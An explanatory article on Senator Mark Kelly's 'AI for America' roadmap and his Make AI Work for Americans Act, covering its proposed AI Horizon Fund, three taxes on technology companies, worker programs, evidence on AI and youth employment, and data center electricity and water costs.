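# Senator Mark Kelly's "AI for America" roadmap and his positions on AI

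## Mark Kelly and the roadmap of September 2025

Mark Kelly, a Democratic US senator from Arizona, released *AI for America* on 17 September 2025. The policy paper, which he calls a roadmap, recommends ways for the United States to handle the economic effects of artificial intelligence. He wants the leading AI companies to pay into a federal fund for workers, energy and water infrastructure, and safety work. Kelly put the paper's central idea into a bill in September 2026.

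Before entering politics, Kelly was a Navy pilot who flew 39 combat missions in the 1991 Gulf War. He then became a NASA astronaut, went to space four times, and commanded the last flight of the shuttle Endeavour. He has served in the Senate since 2 December 2020. According to his Senate office's *About Mark*, he sits on the Armed Services, Intelligence, Aging, Environment and Public Works, and Joint Economic committees, and is the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Armed Services subcommittee on Airland. In 2022 he helped negotiate the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories in the United States, and he presents it as a model for what government could do about AI.

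He may also run for president in 2028. Stephanie Murray reported on the possibility in August (*In Tucson, Sen. Mark Kelly hints at 2028 bid*, 2026). By October, Arizona's other Democratic senator, Ruben Gallego, was also weighing a run, according to an Arizona Republic story quoted in Political Wire's *Kelly and Gallego Headed for Campaign Collision* (2026). Politico reported on 19 November 2026 that Emma Brown, a longtime confidant, will rejoin Kelly's political staff in December while he decides whether to run (cited in Political Wire, *Mark Kelly Brings Back Top Political Aide*, 2026).

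### The case for making AI companies pay

Kelly presented the roadmap on the day of its release at a Washington conference held by the news site Axios. Axios reported in *Mark Kelly* that he had approached industry beforehand, hoped for Republican support, and would introduce legislation "eventually". He told Punchbowl News that he wrote the roadmap because "I kind of felt like we were lacking a real plan." His office reprinted part of that interview in *In the News*.

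The roadmap has four substantive chapters. The first proposes the AI Horizon Fund, a federal trust fund that would collect money from AI companies and spend it without annual approval from Congress. The second covers workers, and the third covers the power and water used by data centers, which are buildings full of computers that train or run AI models. The fourth is about public trust, and Kelly's main proposal is outside testing of models before release.

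The same argument supports all four. An AI company needs people who can build its data centers and use its products, a grid that can power the data centers, and communities willing to have them nearby. Schools, utilities and governments supply much of this. Kelly writes that companies that take the profits and put nothing back "threaten the foundations of their own success". "You're not going to have customers if people don't have jobs," he said on stage.

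This appeal to self-interest is not enough to create a fund. A trained workforce helps every AI company, including one that paid nothing toward it, so each has a reason to let the others pay. The usual remedy is to make payment compulsory, but Kelly is vague about that. He writes of "contributions", and in the Axios interview excerpts that his office published in *ICYMI*, he asks people to think of the Fund as a partnership. The Arizona Republic called it a new tax. The roadmap contains a short list of possible charges, which Kelly offers as a starting point for conversation without committing to any of them.

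He is also imprecise about who would pay. Mostly he means frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models. But in one passage he wants to tap the profits of the big companies "developing and deploying AI", which could include many companies besides the model developers, and Punchbowl News read him that way.

### What workers would get

The chapter on workers has six recommendations, most of them about training. Kelly would use the Fund to pay for training through union apprenticeships, community colleges and partnerships with employers, and he would expand apprenticeships for young people. He wants the courses to cover more than AI. Data centers need new power supply, and he sees the construction work as a chance to train people in clean energy for the longer term. His second recommendation is to make more of the chips, energy systems and other components for data centers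 in the United States. It follows the same reasoning, that the boom creates skilled manual jobs as well as digital ones. His example is a ten-day Quick Start program at Arizona's Maricopa community colleges, which prepares people for semiconductor jobs.

The next two recommendations deal with the training system. Kelly wants programs across the country to share curricula and assessments, so that an employer in Georgia can recognize a certificate from Arizona. He also wants Congress to require the public workforce system (the federally supported job centers, local workforce boards and state labor agencies) to offer AI literacy courses on a large scale. He would expand individual training accounts, which use public money to pay for courses that eligible workers choose.

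He proposes an "AI economic adjustment program" for people whose jobs disappear, with more generous unemployment insurance, along with retraining that could begin before a layoff. In his sixth recommendation, Kelly asks the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that measures employment, to collect data on where employers deploy AI, on jobs created and lost, and on whether retraining works, and to report it in near real time.

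Kelly wants a new adjustment program because he thinks Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered training and support to workers who lost their jobs to imports or offshoring, "too often failed workers". He says it had too little money and struggled to keep pace with a fast-changing labor market. He wants workers to have more notice, and cash benefits that give them time to decide between retraining, starting a business or something else. He does not specify a benefit level, duration or cost.

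Robert Robb, an Arizona columnist who admits to a predisposition against industrial policy, draws a different lesson from the same history in *Mark Kelly's government-heavy approach to AI*. He agrees that federal retraining has a poor record, but he attributes it to the limits on what any government can know about the jobs private employers will need to fill, which a larger budget would not fix. Neither man cites an evaluation of the old program, so the disagreement remains unresolved. Still, two parts of Kelly's plan partly address Robb's point. Apprentices train for jobs that employers already have, so officials don't have to forecast them, and better labor data would make any remaining forecasts better informed.

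Robb argues that higher unemployment benefits make a labor market less flexible, citing Western Europe. But he concedes that a more extensive safety net could be the right response if AI destroys jobs much faster than it creates them.

The roadmap also discusses power in the workplace at length, mostly outside its numbered recommendations. Kelly calls union representation "essential" if workers are to share in the gains from AI. He wants employers to talk with workers and unions about how and when they use AI and how they collect data. He also wants national guardrails against "intrusive surveillance and abusive automated management". Automated management is the use of software to direct or judge workers in place of a human manager. Kelly drafts no rules for any of this. He is more specific when he mentions incentives for companies that involve workers in designing and deploying AI, and he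 raises the possibility of rethinking the work week as productivity rises.

### Where the 12 million comes from

How much of this the country needs depends on how many people AI will push out of their jobs. Kelly's headline number is 12 million "job transitions" by 2030, which appears near the start of his chapter on workers and directly under the title of his office's press release, *Kelly Releases AI for America*. The number comes from the McKinsey Global Institute's *Generative AI and the future of work in America* (July 2023).

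The institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, estimated that 11.8 million Americans worked in occupations with shrinking demand and might have to move to a different line of work by 2030. The estimate counts changes of occupation, such as a cashier becoming a health aide, but not a cashier's move to another shop. Automation, including generative AI, was the largest cause, but the total also included the effects of online shopping, an aging population, federal infrastructure spending and the shift away from oil and gas. More than four-fifths of the expected moves were out of food service, customer service and sales, office support and production work.

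The institute modeled the mix of jobs and did not predict their total number or forecast unemployment. It wrote that its research did not lead to the conclusion that generative AI would wipe out jobs, though it could not rule out short-term losses. It expected the occupations most exposed to generative AI to keep adding jobs through 2030.

The 12 million figure is also not unusually large. Spread over the eight years from 2022 to 2030, it comes to 1.5 million moves a year. The institute counted 8.6 million moves from 2019 through 2022, close to 2.9 million a year. It put that at 50 percent above the previous three years, which implies about 1.9 million a year before the pandemic. The comparison is rough because it sets a projection beside a count, but McKinsey (2024) reached much the same view in a later newsletter, describing the American figure as "in line with the prepandemic norm". In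 Europe, by contrast, the firm expected the pace to double.

Kelly's sentence in the roadmap is accurate, since it describes labor demand growing in some fields and shrinking in others. But because it appears at the start of a chapter on AI, most readers will attribute all 12 million transitions to AI, and many will mistake a transition for a layoff. At the Axios event, Kelly warned of a future in which "10 million people have lost their jobs to AI", a different and far more alarming claim, for which he gave no source. The 12 million figure could still prove too low, because the institute published it eight months after the release of ChatGPT, when it could only guess how quickly the technology would improve.

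Evidence from 2026 is a better guide, and it is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers through June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. The shortfall was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

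The three economists do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Their summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms or control for interest rates and remote work, but shrinks when they account for education. Part of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. These findings are hard to read as proof either way, but the gap has kept widening well after interest rates peaked, which is a reason to take the AI explanation seriously.

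Some studies from other countries also find an effect on young workers, while others find none. In *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more sharply since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But contract terminations were also falling, and firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people as other firms. Canada's national statistics agency found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

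The American and French findings both place the change mainly in hiring, which matters for the design of Kelly's program. Graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, and advance notice of layoffs does not help them. Kelly warns in the roadmap that recent graduates could find it harder to get entry-level work, and his youth apprenticeships fit that problem much better than his adjustment program does. The findings also make his request for data on AI deployment look more valuable, since economists cannot yet settle what caused the gap.

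### Reception

Kelly's office gathered a long list of supporters. Barack Obama wrote that "we need more ideas like the ones" Kelly had outlined. The Teamsters union thanked him for wanting to involve organized labor, and Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, and the economics program of Third Way, a center-left think tank, were also favorable. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more measured, calling the report "a good starting point". The Washington Examiner's *U.S. Sen. Mark Kelly presents 'AI for America' roadmap* reported nearly two dozen public backers, including Julie Su, a former secretary of labor, Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, and the head of the Arizona AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation. No frontier AI company appears in the office's round-up of praise, although Kelly calls those companies partners.

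Reporters doubted that any of the roadmap would pass. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. Axios, in a story that Kelly's office included in its round-up, called the plan a sharp departure from President Trump's pro-growth AI Action Plan and saw "no clear path" to enactment any time soon. Congress had passed one law on deepfakes that year, with White House backing, but nothing as sweeping as Kelly's proposals. Kelly's favorite precedent, the CHIPS Act, had also lost some of its appeal, since Trump had attacked it and his administration had rewritten its terms. Puck questioned the plan's funding, because Kelly wanted to draw on "enormous profits" and few big technology companies, apart from chipmakers such as Nvidia, were then making any profit from AI.

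Robb took the same point further, arguing that if AI developers do become very profitable, they will pay more through the ordinary corporate income tax, and that Kelly has not explained why they should face a higher rate than other industries. Kelly would presumably reply that they place unusual demands on the grid and the labor market. That argument is stronger for electricity, where a utility can measure the demand, than for jobs, where other companies decide to replace workers. Robb adds that young AI companies reinvest what they earn, so a levy would take money from research and weaken the United States against China, which Kelly says he wants to beat. He also asks who would decide how to spend the Fund. Kelly wants its governance insulated from short-term political and business pressure, but he does not say who would govern it or who would choose them.

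The role for unions disturbs Robb most. He expects the largest gains from AI to come from ordinary companies that use it to raise productivity, and he thinks consulting workers and unions would slow those companies down and delay or shrink the benefit to everyone. Kelly argues in the roadmap that collaboration protects companies as well as their employees, and that both can benefit when developers design tools to serve workers' goals. He also wants national guardrails on surveillance and automated management to reduce "employee distrust and uncertainty". Robb does not estimate the size of the delay, and Kelly cites no study of the benefits. Kelly also leaves open whether companies would be subsidized for consulting their workers or legally required to do so. A subsidy would not delay companies that declined it, but a legal requirement could cause the delays Robb fears. The payroll data modestly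 support Kelly's side. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the declines in employment among young workers were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automates tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers.

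## The Make AI Work for Americans Act: taxing AI companies to support workers

Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026, a year and a week after releasing the roadmap. The bill would create the AI Horizon Fund and three taxes to pay for it.

The roadmap only sketched the Fund. Kelly wanted it to run on mandatory spending, which is set by standing law and doesn't need Congress's approval each year. Social Security is funded this way, whereas Congress can cut most federal job training in any annual budget. Mandatory spending would let a community college plan a program several years ahead, but it would also give Congress fewer chances to stop a failing program. Kelly also wanted the Fund to have "clear accountability measures" and protection from political and business pressure. He suggested three possible bases for the companies' payments: their use of public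 resources such as power, water and land, their profits from AI-powered advertising tools, and their windfalls from AI.

### From roadmap to bill

The bill would tax digital advertising revenue, AI usage and the "excess profits" of AI firms, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The usage tax, which depends on how much data an AI system generates, replaces the roadmap's proposed charge for power, water and land. The bill keeps versions of the roadmap's other two proposals, but it taxes advertising revenue rather than profits, so a company would owe that tax even in a year when it lost money.

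Kelly has also narrowed what the Fund would pay for. In the roadmap, it was mainly meant to prepare workers and strengthen energy and water systems. The programs Roll Call describes are for workers, the unemployed and small businesses, and Sen. Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) likewise presents the Fund as support for "workers, jobseekers, and communities".

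The measure's known provisions cover taxes and spending and put no limits on what an AI model may do, although local coverage by O'Sullivan (2026), *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation*, called it regulation. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, had noticed the same tendency in the roadmap in *Democrats pivot on AI*. It suggested that setbacks for state AI laws might be pushing Democrats away from restricting AI models and toward taxing the industry.

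A council of AI experts, including members from labor, higher education and workforce development, would oversee the Fund. This partly answers Robb, who had asked who would decide how to spend the money under the roadmap. But unions run apprenticeships and colleges run training courses, so some members could come from organizations that stand to receive grants. Shielding the council from politicians and AI companies would not prevent these conflicts of interest. The council's independence also depends heavily on who appoints its members and who can dismiss them, which Roll Call does not report.

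The Fund would start with a $30 billion appropriation and repay it to the Treasury over time. This is in effect a loan that lets the programs begin before the taxes have raised much. Kelly's roadmap had suggested taking some of the initial money from outdated federal programs. Borrowing lets him avoid a fight over which programs are outdated, but it commits part of the early tax revenue to repayment and leaves ordinary taxpayers to cover the loss if the taxes raise less than expected.

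### The three taxes

All three taxes target the largest technology companies. Roll Call gives no rates or thresholds for them, although Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, calls the bill's revenue proposals "admirably detailed".

The companies most likely to pay the advertising tax are Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Both earn most of their revenue from advertising. The tax presumably appeals to Kelly because this revenue already exists and is easy to find in company accounts. But it is only loosely related to jobs, since a company can sell many ads without putting anyone out of work, and an AI developer that sells no ads would owe nothing under it.

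Congress imposed excess profits taxes during both world wars and the Korean War, and each time the difficulty was deciding how much profit is normal. One method taxes profit above the company's average in earlier years. Another taxes profit above a set return on the capital investors have put in. Suppose a company with $200 billion of invested capital earns $50 billion in a year. If the law allows a 10 percent return, $20 billion is normal and $30 billion is excess. If the law uses earlier profits instead, and those averaged $40 billion, only $10 billion is excess.

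A young AI developer that has never made a profit has an earlier average of zero or less, so the first method would treat nearly all of its first real profit as excess. The second method would count much less of it as excess, because these companies have raised and spent enormous amounts of capital.

### Measuring AI by the kilobyte

The usage tax is the most novel of the three and has drawn the sharpest criticism. Andrew Leahey (2026) points out in Bloomberg Tax that the bill taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of binary data. A kilobyte measures the size of a file, not the work a computer did to produce it.

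A 500-word page of plain text takes up about 3 kilobytes, or roughly a third of a unit, while a generated image might take up 1.5 megabytes, or 150 units. At any flat rate, the tax on the image would be 500 times the tax on the page. A 100,000-word novel comes to about 600 kilobytes, or 60 units, so the tax on it would be less than half the tax on the image, though a large language model would almost certainly do far more computation to write the novel than an image model would to generate the image.

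A developer could also cut its tax bill by switching file formats. Compressing the same image to 300 kilobytes would reduce the tax from 150 units to 30, even though generating it took the same computation. A model may work through thousands of words of intermediate reasoning before it gives a one-line answer. If the tax counts only the answer, some of the uses of AI that need the most computation would go almost untaxed.

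Kilobytes still have some merit as a unit because they are the same at every company and an auditor can count them without knowing how a model works. The obvious alternative is the token, the fragment of text that a language model processes, but each developer divides text into tokens differently. A tax on computation itself would require access to the companies' hardware records.

A tax on usage also need not track computation if it is meant only to tax consumption. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood distinguish taxes on AI services at the point of consumption from taxes on the capital that produces them, such as chips and data centers. They argue that consumption taxes can raise money without deterring investment, and they accept a fee on generated words or images if it falls on final users. Their example counts words and images separately. Kelly could fix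 much of his tax the same way, with one rate for text and others for images and video.

He would still have to account for business customers. Many users of AI are companies that need it to make something else. If the developer passes the tax on to them, it raises their production costs, and Korinek and Lockwood want to avoid taxes that do that.

### What the money would buy

The bill's largest promise to individual workers is to raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of their previous wages for 26 weeks. A worker who had earned $1,000 a week would get at least $750 a week, or $19,500 over the full period. Arizona set its maximum benefit at $320 a week in 2022. Under that cap, the same worker would get $8,320 over 26 weeks, so Kelly's bill would add at least $11,180.

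If the Fund spent its opening $30 billion paying that whole gap for workers in this position, and all of them stayed unemployed for the full 26 weeks, the money would cover about 2.7 million people and leave nothing for any other program. The cost per person would usually be lower, because many people find work sooner and many states pay more than Arizona. But the Fund is also supposed to pay back the $30 billion.

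As Roll Call describes it, the increase is not limited to people who lost their jobs to AI. That makes the program easier to run, since no official would have to decide whether software or a weak economy caused a particular layoff. It also makes the program more expensive, and AI companies would help pay for unemployment they did not cause. Roll Call also mentions no cap on the benefit. Without one, a software engineer who had earned $4,000 a week would receive $3,000.

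The bill's second main program would fund "paid service-to-career pathways" into jobs that depend on human judgment, trust, physical presence and relationships. Care work and teaching are plausible examples. Sperling describes the idea as a major expansion of national service, and he thinks it could give entry-level workers whom AI is displacing some experience and managerial skill. The paid service jobs would also be open to graduates who cannot find a first job, whom the roadmap's adjustment program would do little to help.

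Kelly assumes that people will keep doing work that relies on human contact, and that there will be permanent jobs at the end of the pathway. The first assumption looks fairly safe for the next few years. The second depends on whether hospitals, schools and care agencies have the money to hire, which a training grant does not give them.

The bill would also support entrepreneurship and small-business programs.

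### The dispute over taxing AI

Kelly's office collected endorsements in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Erika McEntarfer, a former commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, welcomed policies that reach both people just starting out and those who lose their jobs in mid-career. Sean O'Brien, the president of the Teamsters, liked that the act gives working people a place in decisions about AI, and said this was how to earn their trust. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, said that in his years building internet platforms, policy arrived long after the consequences. This time, he wants protections in place before the disruption.

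The supporters give two different reasons for taxing AI companies. Jon Shirley, the former Microsoft president who also backed the roadmap, argues that the companies bringing in AI should pay to repair the harm it will cause. Kelly's press release instead says that the companies that gain most from AI should pay their fair share. Leahey's other complaint, that the bill does not convincingly link AI with economic harm, is a strong objection to Shirley's argument. The usage tax would treat a chatbot that replaces a clerk exactly like one that helps a nurse, and an employer who lays off half an office would owe nothing directly. The complaint has less force against Kelly's argument, because a tax on those who benefit does not require showing who caused the harm. But Kelly would then need to answer Robb, who asked why AI companies should pay more than other profitable businesses.

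Taxes more closely linked to layoffs have been proposed. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists several that employers would pay, including a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers, but recommends no single approach. In one poll it cites, 69 percent of working-class voters favored funding support for workers by taxing large corporations that replace them with AI. That figure deserves some caution because a political group, Working Families Power, published the poll. The poll also measured support for a tax on employers, which is not what Kelly has proposed.

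The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors simple and neutral taxes, responded to Kelly's earlier proposal by objecting to designing tax policy around AI, because the range of possible economic outcomes is so wide. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* makes a similar case against taxing computing power, criticizing "oversimplified and overconfident predictions" about decades of technological change, but accepts that AI may warrant changes to the tax system later. Bloomberg's April 2026 editorial *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* criticizes taxes meant to slow the displacement of workers.

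Uncertainty about AI's effects is a weaker argument against Kelly's taxes than it appears. If AI matters less than people expect, companies will generate less data and make smaller windfall profits, so the taxes will collect less. His spending would not adjust in the same way, because the higher unemployment benefits would apply regardless of AI's effects. Ramzanali notes that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor, and that the law taxes capital more lightly. If AI moves income from wages to capital, revenue will fall even as the economy grows. That is a good reason to reconsider how the country taxes capital in general, but a less direct argument for a special tax on chatbots.

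The Bloomberg editorial's argument mostly doesn't apply to Kelly, who says he wants the AI boom to continue. Gordon and Patel explain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the aim of a tax has to be settled first, because a tax will not both slow AI much and raise a lot of money. Kelly needs revenue, so he should want low rates on a broad base that companies cannot easily shrink. The advertising tax comes closest to that, and the usage tax is the furthest from it because companies can shrink its base by compressing files. Patel and Aparna Mathur have since surveyed the competing proposals in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026).

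Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the three leading developers, are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. An excess profits tax would also collect nothing from them while they have no profits. It is the only one of the bill's three taxes that depends on high profits, although Roll Call concludes that the bill as a whole does. A developer would owe the usage tax even while losing money. That makes the usage tax a more dependable source of revenue, but it also strengthens Robb's warning that a levy would take money these companies would otherwise put into research.

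The profits are at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell AI infrastructure or the products that deliver AI to users. Robb expected successful AI companies to pay their share through the ordinary corporate income tax. Ramzanali's figures, which come from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, give that expectation little support. They put the effective federal rate at 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon, against a statutory rate of 21 percent. The five companies together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, two and a half times the Fund's opening appropriation. Closing some of those breaks might raise more than a new tax and would not require defining a unit of AI.

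The AI developers have not rejected paying more in taxes. Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital gains or corporate income, or new taxes related to automated labor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for policy action on the inequality that AI could cause, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. Neither company would tell Fortune whether it supports a tax on tokens (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

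### The Sanders and Casar bills

That story concerned a House bill. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 7 August 2026 with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California, according to Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). The bill would tax tokens and use the money to create jobs directly, in fields such as housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor would award competitive grants, and each job would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health coverage comparable to that of federal employees, and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.

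Casar's plan makes more sense than Kelly's if AI destroys jobs faster than the economy creates them, because retraining helps little when nobody is hiring. Kelly's plan is better suited to a milder disruption, in which most people need time and help to find different work. The service jobs in Kelly's plan bring it slightly closer to Casar's.

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has proposed a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The tax would take 50 percent of their equity and extend to new companies once they are large enough, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to taxpayers and spend on education, health care and housing.

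A tax paid in stock can collect from unprofitable companies, since they can still be worth a great deal, and the public would gain if their value rose. But the public would also bear half the loss if the boom collapsed, possibly just when displaced workers needed help. The government would also hold voting shares in companies it has to regulate. Kelly's taxes bring in cash and give the government no say in running the companies.

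### Where the bill stands

Kelly's bill had no co-sponsors the day after he introduced it, and neither did Sanders's. Kelly's office did not immediately answer when Roll Call asked how much the taxes would raise each year. Without that figure, nobody can judge whether the Fund could pay the benefits Kelly promises and repay its $30 billion. Targeted News Service reported on 13 October that the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, had analyzed the bill.

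Democrats have not united behind a single plan for the economic effects of AI. Republican senator Josh Hawley has called taxing AI companies "not bad", but no Republican had signed on to Kelly's bill when he introduced it. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will expire and Kelly will have to reintroduce it.

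## Data centers, electricity bills and water

The Make AI Work for Americans Act focuses on workers, so Kelly's plans for data centers now depend largely on other measures. As recently as March 2026, he described the Fund to a Brookings audience as a way to build up the grid, saying the cost "can't be on rate payers, homeowners, and small businesses", MeriTalk reported.

### How a data center can raise a household's bill

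Utilities recover the cost of a new power plant or transmission line over many years through their rates. Kelly objects that they traditionally spread this cost over all customers, including families who did not need the new equipment. According to Latitude Media, large users have always paid for the electricity they consume, but not necessarily for the grid upgrades they require. The owner of a large new power plant, by contrast, has to put up collateral and pay for the upgrades needed to connect it.

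In a hypothetical example, a utility serves one million households that all use the same amount of electricity. Excluding fuel, its plants and lines cost $1 billion a year, so each household pays $1,000 a year for them. A developer plans a data center that will use as much electricity as 250,000 households, and the utility builds a plant and lines for it that cost another $300 million a year.

If everyone pays the same rate, the utility spreads $1.3 billion over the equivalent of 1.25 million households. Each household's bill rises to $1,040, and the data center pays $260 million, which is $40 million less than it costs to serve. If the data center never opens, the households cover the whole $1.3 billion, at $1,300 each. A contract that made the developer pay $300 million a year, whether or not it used the power, would keep each household's bill at $1,000.

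A data center can also lower bills. If the utility had spare capacity and could serve the data center for an extra $200 million a year, each household would pay $960. The harm to other customers depends on how much new equipment a data center needs and on who pays if the expected demand never comes.

That demand is hard to forecast. Utilities now project that peak demand will grow by 166 gigawatts by 2030, according to the *GRID SAVINGS ACT*, a summary of proposed legislation from the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. A few years ago, they expected it to grow by only 24 gigawatts.

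### Checking the roadmap's numbers

Kelly writes that data centers use about 4 percent of American electricity, up from under 2 percent in 2018, and could use 12 percent by 2030. The 4 percent figure comes from a 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center. The 2030 projection comes from a 2025 paper by the research group Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that works closely with utilities.

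His upper figure looks closer to the middle of the range in newer estimates from the laboratory and EPRI. The laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts data centers' share of US electricity at 4.7 percent in 2024 and projects 11.8 percent in 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects 9 to 17 percent by 2030. In Arizona, the share could exceed 20 percent, according to E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, which also draws on EPRI's work.

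The laboratory's researchers start from the number of servers and chips that manufacturers have shipped or expect to ship. They multiply this by the power each machine draws, then add cooling and other building loads. When Smith and colleagues assumed that servers answering users' requests were busier and drew more power while idle, their estimate for 2030 rose by more than a fifth. They did not model technological breakthroughs or shortages of grid power.

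Kelly also says that the country will need over 50 gigawatts of new generation within five years. He cites a report by Bloom Energy, which sells power systems to data centers and so benefits from high forecasts, but the laboratory's forecast supports the number. It expects data centers' annual use to rise from 192 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 649 in 2030, and the increase is equivalent to about 52 gigawatts running around the clock. Utilities will have to plan for more than average use. The laboratory estimates that data centers will need 148 gigawatts of grid connections in total in 2030, assuming they use half of that capacity on average.

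Smith and colleagues expect data centers to account for only about a third of the growth in electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. Even if every data center paid its full costs, the rest of that growth could still raise household bills.

The roadmap's water figure is weaker. Kelly writes that a data center can use 5 million gallons a day for cooling, roughly the daily needs of 10,000 to 50,000 people, and cites a Washington Post article from April 2023. That works out to a plausible 100 gallons each for 50,000 people, but 500 gallons each for 10,000, far more than people use at home. The 5 million gallons is also what one site can use, not an average, so it is little help in estimating the industry's total.

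A data center's water use depends largely on its cooling system. Evaporating water removes heat efficiently, while cooling with air uses much less water but usually more electricity. In a desert state, saving water can therefore increase demand on the grid. Kelly recommends developing new cooling technologies, which could ease this trade-off.

### Which recommendations could become law

The infrastructure chapter has three principles. Under "fair cost sharing", companies would pay for the new equipment they need, so that customers and taxpayers do not have to pay for it if AI falls short of expectations. "Sustainable and reliable infrastructure" means using the boom to build power and water systems with long-term benefits. "Community partnership" means that data centers should expand their neighbors' access to affordable power and clean water instead of competing with them for it.

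Kelly's eight recommendations for carrying out these principles range from fairly concrete to very general. The one on public reporting is the closest to something Congress could pass. He wants clear standards for measuring and disclosing environmental impacts, including energy, water and emissions. A bill would mainly need to specify who reports, to whom and when. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, has already joined a Delaware Democrat on two bills to make large data centers more transparent, according to KSL's *Utah senator proposes bills on data center transparency*.

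Kelly wants utilities to raise capital quickly and recover it without burdening the places that host data centers, but his recommendation does not choose a method. Options include a separate rate for very large users, an upfront charge for grid upgrades or a minimum payment. These would be difficult for a senator to enact because state commissions, not Congress, regulate most retail electricity rates. The Senate bill that Latitude Media describes would instead work through the interstate transmission system, and would cover only users above 150 megawatts that want to connect to it. That would effectively exempt the main Texas grid, which has more large projects waiting to connect than any other.

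Kelly also wants data centers to help stabilize the grid with batteries and backup generation. During a heat wave, for example, a data center could run on its own supply and leave more power for everyone else. Regulators could make this a condition of connecting to the grid, but Kelly doesn't say whether he would require or pay for it. Many backup generators burn diesel, so relying on them could conflict with his call for clean air.

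Kelly argues that solar and batteries alone cannot reliably power the AI sector and calls for an "innovation pipeline" for geothermal, nuclear and other clean sources, but the roadmap sets no targets or subsidies for them. A separate bill he introduced with two Republicans, Senator Cynthia Lummis and Representative Byron Donalds, is more specific. According to the Gila Herald's *Kelly, Lummis, and Donalds Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Cut Nuclear Construction Costs*, it directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to write rules allowing ordinary commercial concrete and steel in parts of a new plant that have no safety function. This could make reactors cheaper, but it is unlikely to add much power by 2030 because reactors take so long to build.

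The section on permitting is much vaguer. Kelly wants consistent standards at every level of government, protection for vulnerable communities and less red tape, but he doesn't name a permit he would speed up or abolish. His remaining recommendations, on research, early use of clean technology and industrial productivity, are goals that would need a lot of work before anyone could write them into a bill.

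### The Rate Payer Protection Pledge

President Trump responded to rising bills with a voluntary agreement. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI were among the companies that signed it at the White House on 4 March 2026, according to the Tampa Free Press' *Florida And Kansas Senators Aim To Keep Big Tech Off Your Electric Bill*. They promised to negotiate separate rates and to pay for infrastructure whether or not they use it. Kelly likened the pledge to a "handshake deal" and said it would not do enough to protect customers, Urbach (2026) reported in *Kelly Outlines His Vision For AI Regulation*.

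The promise to pay regardless of use would prevent the worst outcome in the example above, in which households pay for a data center that never opens. Kelly's criticism is about enforcement. A company that signs a binding contract with a utility on those terms would have to honor it, but a pledge to negotiate does not guarantee a contract.

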